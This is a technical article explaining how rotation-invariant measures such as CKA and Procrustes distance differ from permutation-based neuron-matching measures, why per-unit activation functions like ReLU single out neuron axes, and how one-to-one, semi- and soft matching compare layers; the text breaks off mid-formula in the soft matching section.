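# Privileged Bases and Permutation-Based Similarity Measures for Neural Representations

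## Background: activations, rotations and permutations

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many simple units, or neurons, that each produce one number per input. Measures of representational similarity take these numbers from two networks and return a score for how alike they are. Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists use the same tools on people and brains. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys the area, with examples ranging from testing a deep network as a model of a brain region to comparing vision models with human observers.

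Rotating a layer's activations does not change the score under most popular similarity measures. These measures depend on the layer's overall geometry, not on its individual units. A smaller family, the permutation-based measures, pairs the units of one network with the units of the other and scores the pairs. The two families can give very different scores for the same two networks, so a claim that the networks "learned the same thing" needs to specify the measure used.

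### The activation matrix

The activation matrix $X$ contains the responses of one network layer's $N$ units to $M$ stimuli, such as images or sentences. It has one row per stimulus and one column per unit.

A row holds the whole layer's response to one stimulus. With $N$ units, each row is a point in $N$-dimensional space, and the full matrix is a cloud of $M$ such points. A column holds one unit's responses to all the stimuli, which neuroscientists call the unit's tuning curve. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) cites the classic example of Hubel and Wiesel, who found neurons in the primary visual cortex of cats that respond selectively to edges of a particular orientation. Tuning curves are harder to interpret in brain regions that deal with navigation or decisions, because neurons there often respond to several variables at once ("mixed selectivity"). Neuroscientists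 have repeatedly debated whether the tuning of a single cell means much in these regions.

The tuning curves (the columns) determine the geometry of the cloud (the rows), since knowing every column is enough to calculate the distance between any two stimuli. However, the tuning curves cannot be recovered from the geometry, because many different sets of columns produce the same distances.

### Two groups of transformations

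The numbering of units is arbitrary. If one network is an exact copy of another with its units listed in a different order, the two should count as identical under any sensible measure. But as Williams, Kunz and colleagues point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, subtracting one activation matrix from the other will almost never give zero. A measure therefore has to be invariant to permutations of the units. A permutation matrix $P$ contains only zeros and ones, with a single one in each row and each column, and the product $XP$ is $X$ with its columns reordered.

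An orthogonal matrix $Q$ is a square matrix that satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying $X$ by $Q$ to get $XQ$ rotates the cloud of points, reflects it, or does both. This preserves all distances and angles between stimuli, but it generally changes the tuning curves because each new column is a weighted sum of the old ones.

The permutation matrices, $\mathcal{P}(N)$, are a very small subset of the orthogonal matrices, $\mathcal{O}(N)$. With two units, $\mathcal{O}(2)$ contains a rotation for every angle and a reflection across every line through the origin, while $\mathcal{P}(2)$ contains only two matrices, one that leaves the units in place and one that swaps them.

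Both sets are groups, which means roughly that transformations can follow one another and can be undone without leaving the set. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, use groups to say what it is for a measure to ignore something. A measure $m$ is invariant to a group if

$$m(X, Y) = m(XT, YT')$$

for all activation matrices $X$ and $Y$ and all members $T$ and $T'$ of the group. The two networks may undergo different transformations. It follows that an invariant measure gives no way to separate two representations that differ only by a member of the group, so whoever picks the measure has already decided which differences count for nothing. Klabunde and colleagues give a case where rotation is the wrong thing to discount: some word embeddings (vectors that stand for words) have axes built to run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark",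 and a rotated copy no longer has those axes.

Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a similarity measure should ignore not just rotations but every invertible linear transformation, since the next layer's weights can undo any of them and leave the network's output unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues objected on several grounds in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They proved that when a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, such a measure gives the same result for every full-rank representation, which makes it useless on wide layers. It also ignores scale, even though separately trained networks tend to develop similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most).

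Some researchers prefer similarity measures that are invariant to orthogonal transformations but not to broader classes of transformation. A fixed rotation of the activations preserves the distances between stimuli. It also leaves the statistics of training unchanged, provided the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction. This is a serious argument for comparing representations by their geometry. Another argument is that the next layer's weights can absorb a rotation. Khosla and Williams reply that this ignores the nonlinearity, which networks apply to each unit separately and therefore along particular axes.

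### Two measures that ignore rotation

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is the measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, still counts it among the most widely used. First subtract from each column its mean. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

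where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

CKA is the cosine of the angle between two $M \times M$ tables, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which hold the dot products between stimuli in each network. The numerator is written in terms of $Y^\top X$, which holds the dot product of every tuning curve in one network with every tuning curve in the other, but it equals the sum of the entrywise products of the two tables. The denominator depends on the same tables. Neither table records which unit produced which activation. Rotating either network's activations leaves its table unchanged, because $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$.

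Procrustes distance gets to the same invariance by another road. Center the columns as before, scale both matrices to a Frobenius norm of 1, and search for the rotation or reflection that brings one cloud as close as possible to the other:

$$d_{\mathcal{O}}(X, Y) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{O}(N)} \lVert X - YQ \rVert_F.$$

Rotating $Y$ by a matrix $R$ beforehand does not change the minimum, because the search then runs over the products $RQ$, which still make up all of $\mathcal{O}(N)$.

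Williams and colleagues treat this formula as one member of a family of distances that differ only in the group of matrices minimized over. Replacing $\mathcal{O}(N)$ with $\mathcal{P}(N)$ gives a permutation-based distance. Because $\mathcal{P}(N)$ is a subset of $\mathcal{O}(N)$, this distance is never lower than the Procrustes distance between the same two matrices, and any gap between the two distances comes from how the representations are oriented relative to the units' axes.

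### A 45-degree example

Networks A and B each have a layer of two units and receive the same four stimuli. In network A, one unit signals color, with activation $c$, and the other signals shape, with activation $s$. Network B's activations are network A's rotated by 45 degrees, so its first unit has activation $(c + s)/\sqrt{2}$ and its second has activation $(s - c)/\sqrt{2}$.

| Stimulus | A: unit 1 | A: unit 2 | B: unit 1 | B: unit 2 |
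|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Red square | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Blue circle | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Blue square | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.71 | 0 |

All four tuning curves have mean zero and length one, and the two within each network are uncorrelated. Plotted as points, A's responses are the corners of a square with level sides, and B's are the corners of the same square rotated by 45 degrees. The two networks' tuning curves have little in common. One of B's units separates red circles from blue squares and has zero response to red squares and blue circles. Neither of B's units signals color or shape alone.

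Three of the four dot products between A's units and B's units are 0.71, and the fourth is −0.71. Each squares to one half, so the numerator of CKA is 2. Both factors in the denominator are $\sqrt{2}$, so the denominator is also 2, and CKA is exactly 1. The Procrustes distance is 0 because rotating B back by 45 degrees recovers A.

The matched correlation is the average correlation between paired units under the best one-to-one pairing. Since the columns have mean zero and unit length, each correlation is a dot product. Pairing first with first and second with second gives two correlations of 0.71, so the average is 0.71. The only other pairing gives −0.71 and 0.71, which average to 0. The matched correlation is therefore 0.71, even though the two networks are identical under both CKA and Procrustes distance. Khosla and Williams extend the measure to layers of different size by splitting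 a unit's weight over several partners, which they call soft matching.

The matched correlation is as high as 0.71 because the layer is tiny, even though no unit in B is equivalent to any unit in A. In a layer of $N$ uncorrelated units, the correlations between the old units and the rotated ones are the entries of $Q$, which for a random rotation have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{N}$. At 1,000 units that is about 0.03. A unit's best match has a higher correlation than this, but still a low one, while CKA stays at 1 for every $N$. Units in real layers are often correlated with one another, which raises the matched correlation by an unknown amount. A matched correlation therefore means little without the score of a randomly rotated copy of the same layer for comparison.

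Although CKA is invariant to rotation, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that the raw score is sensitive to duplicated features and to unequal scaling. In the example, adding a third unit to A that copies its color unit lowers the CKA between the old layer and the new one from 1 to 0.95, because color now counts twice in the table of dot products between stimuli.

### Privileged axes and shared axes

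Whether CKA gives the right result for A and B depends on whether the axes of a layer mean anything. That involves two separate questions, which people often treat as one.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that a layer of a network has a privileged basis when something about the architecture makes its axes special, such as an activation function that acts on each unit separately. They contrast this with word embeddings. If all the embeddings are multiplied by a random invertible matrix and the weights that follow are multiplied by its inverse, the model computes the same function with entirely different coordinates, so there is no reason to inspect any particular coordinate. The term also applies when training singles out axes that the architecture treats alike. A privileged basis encourages features to align with units but does not guarantee that they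 will.

A basis is convergent if separately trained networks arrive at the same axes, up to the numbering of units. A privileged basis need not be convergent. If networks A and B both pass each unit through an activation function, both have a privileged basis, but they still share no axis. It is safer to infer a privileged basis from convergence, because if many networks with independent random starting weights settle on the same tuning curves, something must have singled out those axes in each of them.

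Khosla and Williams contrast two hypotheses. Under the convergent basis hypothesis ("tuning matters"), networks trained from different initial weights converge on similar tuning curves. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis ("geometry is all you need"), they may converge on similar subspaces, but with axes rotated arbitrarily from one network to the next. One way to test this is to rotate one network's activations gradually and recompute the matched correlation with the other network. If the networks share axes, the correlation should fall as the rotation grows. If the axes are arbitrary, there is no reason to expect a steady decline. A rotation-invariant measure cannot distinguish the hypotheses because it stays constant in either case. The axes may also be only partly shared, with a matched correlation well above that of a random rotation but still far below 1.

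### Superposition, sparse autoencoders, the residual stream and universality

The discussion so far has been about matching units. Much recent work instead studies features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, usually as directions in activation space. These directions need not align with any single unit.

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a toy model that stored five features in two dimensions, with their directions forming a pentagon, once each feature was absent 90% of the time. The overlap causes interference, which is tolerable as long as few features are active together.

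A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained on another model's activations to separate such features. It reconstructs each activation vector from a few active entries in a large dictionary of learned directions. Each entry, called an SAE feature, has an encoder that computes its value from the activations and a decoder direction used to reconstruct them. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes using this method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Dictionary entries have no particular order, so comparing two dictionaries is again a matching problem.

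In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the residual stream is a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Later authors credit this description to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Because every layer reads and writes through a linear map, the stream's coordinates should in theory have no special significance. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that some of them stand out in practice.

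Universality is the claim that separately trained models learn the same features. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it as an openly speculative thesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.) Researchers have since applied the word to narrower findings too, as when *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* calls features universal if two particular vision models share them. Olah and colleagues also recognized that it is hard to tell whether two features are the same. Detectors for fur texture and for dog bodies would correlate strongly over ordinary photographs despite being importantly different features, so a high correlation between two units, even after the best possible matching, does not by itself show that they detect the same thing.

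## Why nonlinear layers single out the neuron axes

Take a network with two layers and no activation function, $f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$, where the input $x$ is a column of numbers and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices. The first layer's activations are $W_1 x$. Now rotate them by an orthogonal matrix $O$. The second layer can compensate by using $W_2 O^{-1}$ in place of $W_2$, since

$$W_2 O^{-1} O W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x.$$

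The output stays the same for every input, as with the word embeddings described earlier. Brown, Vyas and Bansal point out in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) that a given unit could therefore represent any feature, depending on $O$.

Most networks have an activation function between the two matrices. A common one is ReLU, which acts on each unit separately, replacing negative numbers with zero and leaving positive ones alone. With this function in place, it matters whether the rotation comes before or after. Take $x = (1, -1)$ and a rotation by 45 degrees:

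- ReLU first, then the rotation: $(1, -1) \to (1, 0) \to (0.71, 0.71)$
- The rotation first, then ReLU: $(1, -1) \to (1.41, 0) \to (1.41, 0)$

The next layer can't correct this difference with another matrix. A second input, $(1, 0)$, shows why. Without the rotation, ReLU sends both inputs to $(1, 0)$. With the rotation first, it sends them to $(1.41, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$. No function can map $(1, 0)$ to both of those points.

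Rotating first can also make ReLU destroy information it would otherwise keep. Without the rotation, ReLU maps the inputs $(0.71, -0.71)$ and $(0, -1.41)$ to different points, $(0.71, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$. With the rotation first, ReLU maps both inputs to $(1, 0)$, and no later layer can recover the difference. The information ReLU discards therefore depends on where the activations lie relative to the units' axes.

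### Which transformations pass through an activation function

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which transformations a layer can absorb. Let $\sigma$ be a function that acts on each unit separately. An invertible matrix $A$ passes through $\sigma$ if there is an invertible matrix $B$ such that

$$\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

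The next layer can then cancel $B$, just as it cancelled $O$ in the linear network. Godfrey and colleagues call the set of all such $A$ the intertwiner group of $\sigma$.

For ReLU, the group consists of the products $PD$, where $P$ is a permutation matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The only allowed changes are therefore renumbering the units and multiplying each one by a positive constant. The rescaling works because $\max(0, ax) = a\max(0, x)$ whenever $a$ is positive. A negative $a$ fails because it swaps the inputs that ReLU keeps with the ones it sets to zero.

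The proof that no mixing of units can pass through is short. Row $i$ of the equation above reads $\sigma(\sum_k a_{ik}x_k) = \sum_k b_{ik}\,\sigma(x_k)$. Differentiating with respect to one input $x_j$ gives

$$a_{ij}\,\sigma'\Big(\sum_k a_{ik}x_k\Big) = b_{ij}\,\sigma'(x_j).$$

Pick a $j$ with $a_{ij} \neq 0$. The right side depends on $x_j$ alone. If the row had a second nonzero entry, changing the corresponding input would change the left side and not the right, unless $\sigma'$ were constant, which would make $\sigma$ linear. So each row of $A$ has exactly one nonzero entry. Since $A$ is invertible, these entries are in different columns, and $A$ is a permutation combined with a rescaling. The argument needs $\sigma$ to be nonlinear and differentiable at all but finitely many points, which covers practically every activation function that acts unit by unit. These functions differ only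 in the rescalings they allow.

| Activation function | Transformations that pass through |
|---|---|
| None (identity) | Every invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Permutations with positive rescalings |
| Leaky ReLU (a small slope for negative inputs) | Same as ReLU |
| Powers, $x^d$ with $d \geq 2$ | Permutations with any nonzero rescalings |
| Gaussian, $e^{-x^2/2}$ | Permutations with sign flips |
| Tanh | Permutations with sign flips |
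| Sigmoid | Permutations only |
| GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | Permutations only |

A small change in the activation function can abruptly change its symmetry group. A leaky ReLU with a slope of 1 for negative inputs is the identity, so every invertible matrix commutes with it. GELU nearly equals ReLU for large inputs, but the two differ around zero, which rules out exact rescaling. Rescaling by factors close to 1 still nearly works in practice.

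Godfrey and colleagues also showed that the neuron axes can be recovered from ReLU's group. If we draw a ray from the origin along the positive half of each axis, the group consists of exactly the invertible matrices that map this set of rays to itself. Any other finite set of rays that the whole group preserves must also lie along the axes, in the positive or negative direction. This is because rescaling one coordinate of a ray with two or more nonzero coordinates can produce infinitely many different rays, which no finite set can contain. The result depends on these rescalings, and the groups for sigmoid and GELU contain only permutations. Permutations also preserve the diagonal ray through $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, so those groups do not pick out the axes uniquely.

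The group describes which transformations the architecture permits, but training can favor some of them over others. For example, weight decay penalizes large weights, so two rescaled versions of a network that compute the same function incur different penalties.

Nonlinearity by itself does not create special axes. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, studies functions that change only the length of the activation vector and keep its direction, such as

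$$f(x) = \tanh(\lVert x \rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

These functions are nonlinear, but they commute with every rotation. The earlier input $(1, -1)$ has length 1.41, and the function shortens it to 0.89. The result is $(0.89, 0)$ whether the 45-degree rotation comes before or after. As in a linear network, the layers can therefore be rotated without changing the network's outputs. Bird uses this to rotate the layers on either side of a weight matrix until each unit connects to only one unit in the next layer, which would generally be impossible with ReLU or tanh. Applying the nonlinearity to one unit at a time is therefore what singles out the neuron axes.

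### The training argument for ignoring rotations

Kornblith and colleagues nonetheless argued that a similarity measure should ignore rotations. Their argument is based partly on training by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in small steps in the direction that lowers the error.

A fixed rotation $O$ after a layer's activation function makes the next layer receive $Oh$ instead of $h$. A training run with this rotation that starts from weights $WO^{-1}$ initially computes the same $Wh$ as a run without it that starts from $W$. The gradient in the rotated run equals the gradient in the other run multiplied by $O^{-1}$, so the two sets of weights remain related by $O^{-1}$ after every step. If the initial weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, $WO^{-1}$ is as likely a starting point as $W$, and the rotation has no effect on the distribution of training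 runs. With an arbitrary invertible matrix in place of $O$, the gradients would no longer be related by the inverse matrix, and the starting distribution would be different.

The training argument is right, at least for plain gradient descent (the popular Adam optimizer adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which breaks the equivalence). It shows that a later layer learns equally well from rotated activations, because the rotation comes between the activation function and the next weight matrix, where everything is linear. But it gives no reason to expect two networks to differ by a rotation in the first place. Khosla and Williams's reply, that nonlinearities act along particular axes, is about the layer that produces the activations. If we rotate before that layer's activation function, we again get two different answers for $(1, -1)$. In a ReLU layer, many rotations can't occur,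 because the outputs are never negative and rotated outputs often would be.

The choice of measure therefore depends on what we want to know. Ignoring rotations is reasonable when studying what a later layer could learn to extract from the activations, since a rotation doesn't change that, but it discards the information needed to study what individual units compute.

Kornblith and colleagues explain why a similarity measure that ignores both rotations and the rescalings that ReLU permits is useless on wide layers. Every invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection, so such a measure would ignore every invertible matrix. CKA ignores rotations but changes when a single unit is rescaled. In the 45-degree example, network A has a color unit and a shape unit. If the color unit's activation is doubled, CKA between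 the old and new layers drops from 1 to 0.86, even though a ReLU network could absorb the change by halving the weights that leave that unit. The matched correlation stays at 1, because correlations do not depend on scale. Permutation-based distances can also be made invariant to these rescalings by normalization. Klabunde and colleagues note that once every column has the same length, a Procrustes search restricted to permutations is invariant to the whole ReLU group.

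### Rotating a trained layer

We can't determine from this algebra how much a rotation would damage a real network. A rotated ReLU might discard some information, and the network might still recover most of its accuracy with retraining.

Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a Myrtle CNN, a simple convolutional network with five layers, trained to about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They multiplied the weights and biases of one layer by a random matrix, froze the network up to and including that layer, and retrained the later layers for as long as the original training. The matrix came from ReLU's group in some runs and was a random orthogonal matrix in others. Accuracy fell significantly more with the orthogonal matrices. Since a random permutation with random rescalings also scrambles the activations thoroughly, the extra loss must come from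 mixing units.

Brown and colleagues extended the test to several layers at once, using a Myrtle CNN that had reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Their procedure was:

1. Multiply the first layer's pre-activations (its values just before the activation function) by a random orthogonal matrix.
2. Freeze that layer and retrain all the others on the same data.
3. Do the same with the second layer, keeping the first two frozen, and continue through the network.

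Accuracy fell significantly despite retraining, and the error grew as the rotations reached deeper layers. Brown and colleagues also froze the same layers at randomly initialized weights and trained the rest. The error rose by a similar amount, so by this measure, rotating the trained layers did about as much harm as never having trained them. Rotating and freezing only one layer at a time still increased the error significantly, and again more so in deeper layers. The first few layers were relatively resistant, which fits earlier work (cited by Brown and colleagues) in which vision networks did well with random features in their early layers.

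Brown and colleagues conclude that a network cannot use an arbitrary basis, which seems right for a layer that has already been trained. But the result depends on freezing the rotated layer. If that layer could keep learning, it could learn the inverse rotation. And if the rotation were there from the start of training, plain gradient descent from Gaussian weights should do just as well as without it, because the layer's own weights come before the rotation and can absorb it. The experiment shows that trained weights are fitted to the axes along which ReLU acts, but not that only one set of features would fit those axes. In the same paper, Brown and colleagues found that separately trained networks do not converge on a unique basis.

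### Moving the axes of the activation function

In these experiments, the axes of the activation function are always the standard ones, with one unit per axis. That leaves open whether something else about the standard axes is responsible, such as the optimizer or the format of the output. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated the two by moving the activation function's axes. Ordinary tanh acts on each coordinate. It can act instead along any set of perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \ldots, b_n$:

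$$\sigma(x) = \sum_{i} \tanh(x \cdot b_i)\, b_i.$$

Bird used a generalization of this formula that also allows more or fewer vectors than dimensions. If training aligns activations with the standard axes for some reason independent of the activation function, moving the $b_i$ should make no difference. If the activation function is responsible, the activations should follow the $b_i$.

The networks were small autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a hidden layer. They reconstructed handwritten digits from MNIST or images from CIFAR. To remove the other likely sources of special axes, Bird used Gaussian initial weights, no normalization and no adaptive optimizer. Bird also chose reconstruction over classification because a classifier usually has one output unit per class, which already favors certain axes. In the main tests, no activation function acted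 before the hidden layer, so any clustering had to come from the learned weights rather than from tanh acting directly on the activations.

To detect clustering, the method takes two of the vectors, $b_i$ and $b_j$, and sweeps a direction around the plane they span. At each angle, it measures the fraction of activation vectors that lie within a cone around that direction, called the "spotlight," which typically extends about 26 degrees from its center. If the activations cluster around the activation function's axes, this fraction rises each time the spotlight passes one of them.

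Before training, the counts were very low. After training, they rose and fell with the position of the activation function's axes. The peaks included around 90% of the data in some planes but close to 0% in many others. Bird then repeated the measurement on one trained MNIST network using random axes, the standard axes and the activation function's axes. Only the last gave a clear signal. This is better evidence of causation than the rotation experiments, because Bird changed only the axes and the activations moved with them.

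However, activations that followed the axes did not always lie on them. When Bird used evenly spaced vectors, one more than the number of dimensions, activations clustered away from the vectors in small autoencoders and around them in larger ones. With many more vectors than dimensions, both patterns appeared. An activation function can evidently influence where activations cluster without drawing them onto its axes. All of these networks were small, and it is unclear how well the results carry over to large models, where several parts of the architecture may favor different axes.

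The Spotlight study also did not compare a function with special axes to one without any. Bird (2025) made this comparison in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* by training autoencoders with either ordinary tanh or the version that acts only on the vector's length. The two functions agree along the standard axes and differ only away from them. With ordinary tanh, the activations tended to form discrete clusters arranged around the axes, whereas with the length-only version they stayed closer to a continuous spread. A comparison of leaky ReLU variants showed a similar tendency. Bird takes this to mean that some of the structure researchers find in individual neurons comes from the activation function and not from the data, and reports preliminary evidence that the clustering is associated with worse reconstruction. If this interpretation is right, two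 networks could have similar-looking axes partly because both use the same activation function, but this would not mean that the same features lie on those axes.

### Privileged axes and interpretable neurons

Besides clustering, researchers who study single neurons need the axes to line up with properties that people can recognize. Godfrey and colleagues tested for this with network dissection, which scores how closely a unit's activity matches predefined visual concepts. In 2017, Bau and colleagues had used the method on an image classifier and found that the number of interpretable units fell as they rotated the layer away from its neuron axes. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50, another image classifier, with and without the ReLU that normally follows each block of layers, and on ConvNeXt, a newer design that has no activation function at that point.

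In the normal ResNet-50, interpretability again fell with rotation. It did not fall in the version without the ReLU, and in ConvNeXt the number of interpretable units increased. These results support the link between activation functions and meaningful neurons, but both models without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units to begin with, so there were fewer for a rotation to destroy.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) describes this link as an incentive rather than a guarantee. It treats a privileged basis as the minimum condition for asking meaningfully whether a neuron is interpretable. Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, correspond to clear features such as curves, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated features.

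Elhage and colleagues propose that layers are not fully aligned with their neurons because superposition pushes against alignment. In a fully aligned layer, every feature's direction has exactly one nonzero coordinate, so there are only as many separate directions as neurons (or twice as many, if positive and negative activations can represent different features). A ReLU layer with 100 neurons that represents 300 features can give at most 100 of them a neuron of their own. The others have to share neurons or spread across several, however strongly the activation function favors the axes.

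## Distances that match neurons one to one or softly

If two ReLU networks each have a privileged basis, we can test whether they share it by checking whether the same tuning curves occur in both. This requires deciding which units to compare. Every matching measure starts from a table that compares each tuning curve $x_i$ in one layer with each tuning curve $y_j$ in the other. The measures differ in how they choose entries from the table, and for some pairs of layers, switching rules changes the score from 0.5 to 1.

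### One-to-one matching

The one-to-one matching distance is the Procrustes distance with permutations in place of rotations:

$$d_{\mathcal{P}}(X, Y) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(N)} \lVert X - YP \rVert_F.$$

It needs two activation matrices with the same stimuli in the same order and the same number of units, $N$. Since $P$ only reorders the columns of $Y$, the squared distance is a sum over pairs of tuning curves:

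$$\lVert X - YP \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - y_{\sigma(i)} \rVert^2,$$

where $\sigma(i)$ is the partner of unit $i$. The task is therefore to pick one entry from each row and each column of a table of squared distances so that the total is as small as possible.

There are $N!$ ways to do this. With only 20 units that is already about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, so trying them all is hopeless. Pairing the two most similar units first and then moving on to the rest is fast, but can go badly wrong. Take two layers of two units with these correlations:

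| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| $x_2$ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If we first match the pair with correlation 0.9, the remaining two units have a correlation of only 0.1, and the average is 0.5. The other pairing averages 0.8.

The solution is to enlarge the set of candidates from permutation matrices to doubly stochastic matrices, which have nonnegative entries and rows and columns that each sum to 1. This larger set includes the permutation matrices and also matrices that split a unit between partners, such as the 2×2 matrix whose entries are all 0.5. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) proves the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, which states that the permutation matrices are exactly the corners of this set. Every doubly stochastic matrix is therefore a weighted average of permutation matrices.

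Let the mismatch of a doubly stochastic matrix $P$ be $\sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \lVert x_i - y_j \rVert^2$. This is linear in $P$, so the mismatch of a weighted average of permutations is the weighted average of their mismatches. An average can't be lower than its lowest member, so splitting units never gives a lower mismatch than the best permutation. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) calls the relaxation "tight" for this reason. The relaxed problem is a linear program, which standard solvers can handle without listing every permutation.

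The argument depends on the cost being a sum over pairs of neurons. If we put a fractional $P$ into $\lVert X - YP \rVert_F$, we would compare $x_i$ with a weighted combination of several units from the other network, which can be closer to $x_i$ than any single one of those units. The minimum could then fall below the true matching distance.

Specialized algorithms are faster than a general solver. Williams and colleagues use the Jonker-Volgenant algorithm, whose running time grows as $N^3$. Filling in the table adds a term that grows as $MN^2$ for $M$ stimuli. The time needed to compute Procrustes distance grows at the same rate, so the stricter measure doesn't take fundamentally more computation.

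The one-to-one distance is also a proper metric. It is symmetric because undoing a permutation is another permutation. For the triangle inequality, let $P$ be the best permutation for $X$ and $Y$, and $R$ the best for $Y$ and $Z$. Then

$$\lVert X - ZRP \rVert_F \le \lVert X - YP \rVert_F + \lVert YP - ZRP \rVert_F = d_{\mathcal{P}}(X, Y) + d_{\mathcal{P}}(Y, Z),$$

because reordering the columns of $Y$ and $ZR$ in the same way leaves the distance between them unchanged. Since $RP$ is itself a permutation, $d_{\mathcal{P}}(X, Z)$ is no larger than the left side. Williams and colleagues care about this because they want to cluster large collections of networks. If two networks are both close to a third, the inequality guarantees that they are fairly close to each other.

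The most obvious limitation is that both layers need the same number of units. Williams and colleagues suggest padding the smaller layer with zeros or projecting both layers onto principal components. Principal components are a poor choice here because they replace the neuron axes, which are what we want to compare. Zero-padding keeps the axes but pairs every surplus unit with one that is always zero.

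One-to-one matching can also produce poor pairs when the two representations have the same number of neurons. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) gives the hypothetical example of one network that uses six filters to represent human faces and another that uses five. Five of the six may match well, but the sixth must be paired with a leftover filter that is almost unrelated to it.

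### Semi-matching and rectangular assignment

Li and colleagues trained four networks with an AlexNet-like architecture on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, from different random starting weights. Besides one-to-one matching, they tried simply giving each unit its most correlated partner in the other network. Graph theorists call this a semi-matching. With centered tuning curves of length one, the score is

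$$s_{\text{semi}}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{N_x} \sum_{i=1}^{N_x} \max_{j} \; x_i^\top y_j,$$

where $N_x$ is the number of units in $X$. The algorithm only has to find the largest entry in each row of the correlation table. Several units may choose the same partner, and some units in $Y$ may have no partner at all. In the two-by-two table above, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both choose $y_1$, which gives an average of 0.85, while $y_2$ goes unused.

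Semi-matching can never score below one-to-one matching, because the largest entry in a row is at least as large as the entry a permutation selects. In the first convolutional layer, Li and colleagues found that the two methods chose the same partner for most units. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match, as we would expect if some units were in the same position as the sixth face filter.

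Rectangular assignment is a compromise for layers of different sizes. It pairs each unit in the smaller layer with a different unit in the larger one. The score, $s_{\mathcal{R}}$, is the average correlation over these pairs, so the larger layer's unmatched units don't affect it.

Both scores favor wide layers. Let $a$ and $b$ be two orthogonal tuning curves of length one, and consider three layers:

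$$X = \{a\}, \qquad Y = \{b\}, \qquad Z = \{a, b\}.$$

The semi-matching score between $X$ and $Y$ is 0, since their only units are uncorrelated. But each of those units is perfectly correlated with a unit in $Z$, so $X$ and $Y$ both score 1 against $Z$. Rectangular assignment gives the same three scores. Anyone who reads these scores as similarities would conclude that $X$ and $Y$ are both identical to $Z$ but have nothing in common. Khosla and Williams make the same point with layers of three, three and six units.

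Semi-matching also depends on the direction of comparison. When each unit in $Z$ is matched to a unit in $X$, the unit with tuning curve $a$ matches a unit in $X$ perfectly and the other has no match, so the score is 0.5. Rectangular assignment isn't defined in that direction, because $X$ has too few units.

A second advantage of width is that more candidate partners make a high correlation more likely by chance. For random, unrelated tuning curves measured on 100 stimuli, the best of 100 candidates has an expected correlation of about 0.25, and the best of 10,000 about 0.37. A wide layer can therefore score as more similar to every other layer without containing more of the right features. Choosing the pairs on one set of stimuli and computing the correlations on another removes this effect, although $X$ would still score 1 against $Z$.

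Semi-matching can still be used to check whether each unit of $X$ has a counterpart somewhere in $Z$, and 1 is the correct score for that purpose, but it doesn't measure how similar the two layers are. A stricter version, which *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses by default, keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's closest match. In the two-by-two table, it would keep only the pair $x_1$ and $y_1$.

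### Soft matching

Khosla and Williams's soft matching distance compares layers of different sizes without letting units go unused. It gives each layer a total weight of 1, divided equally among its units, and allows a unit to split its share over several partners. The shares form a matrix $P$ with $N_x$ rows and $N_y$ columns. Its entries are nonnegative, each row sums to $1/N_x$, and each column sums to $1/N_y$. The set of all such matrices is the transportation polytope, $\mathcal{T}(N_x, N_y)$, and the distance is

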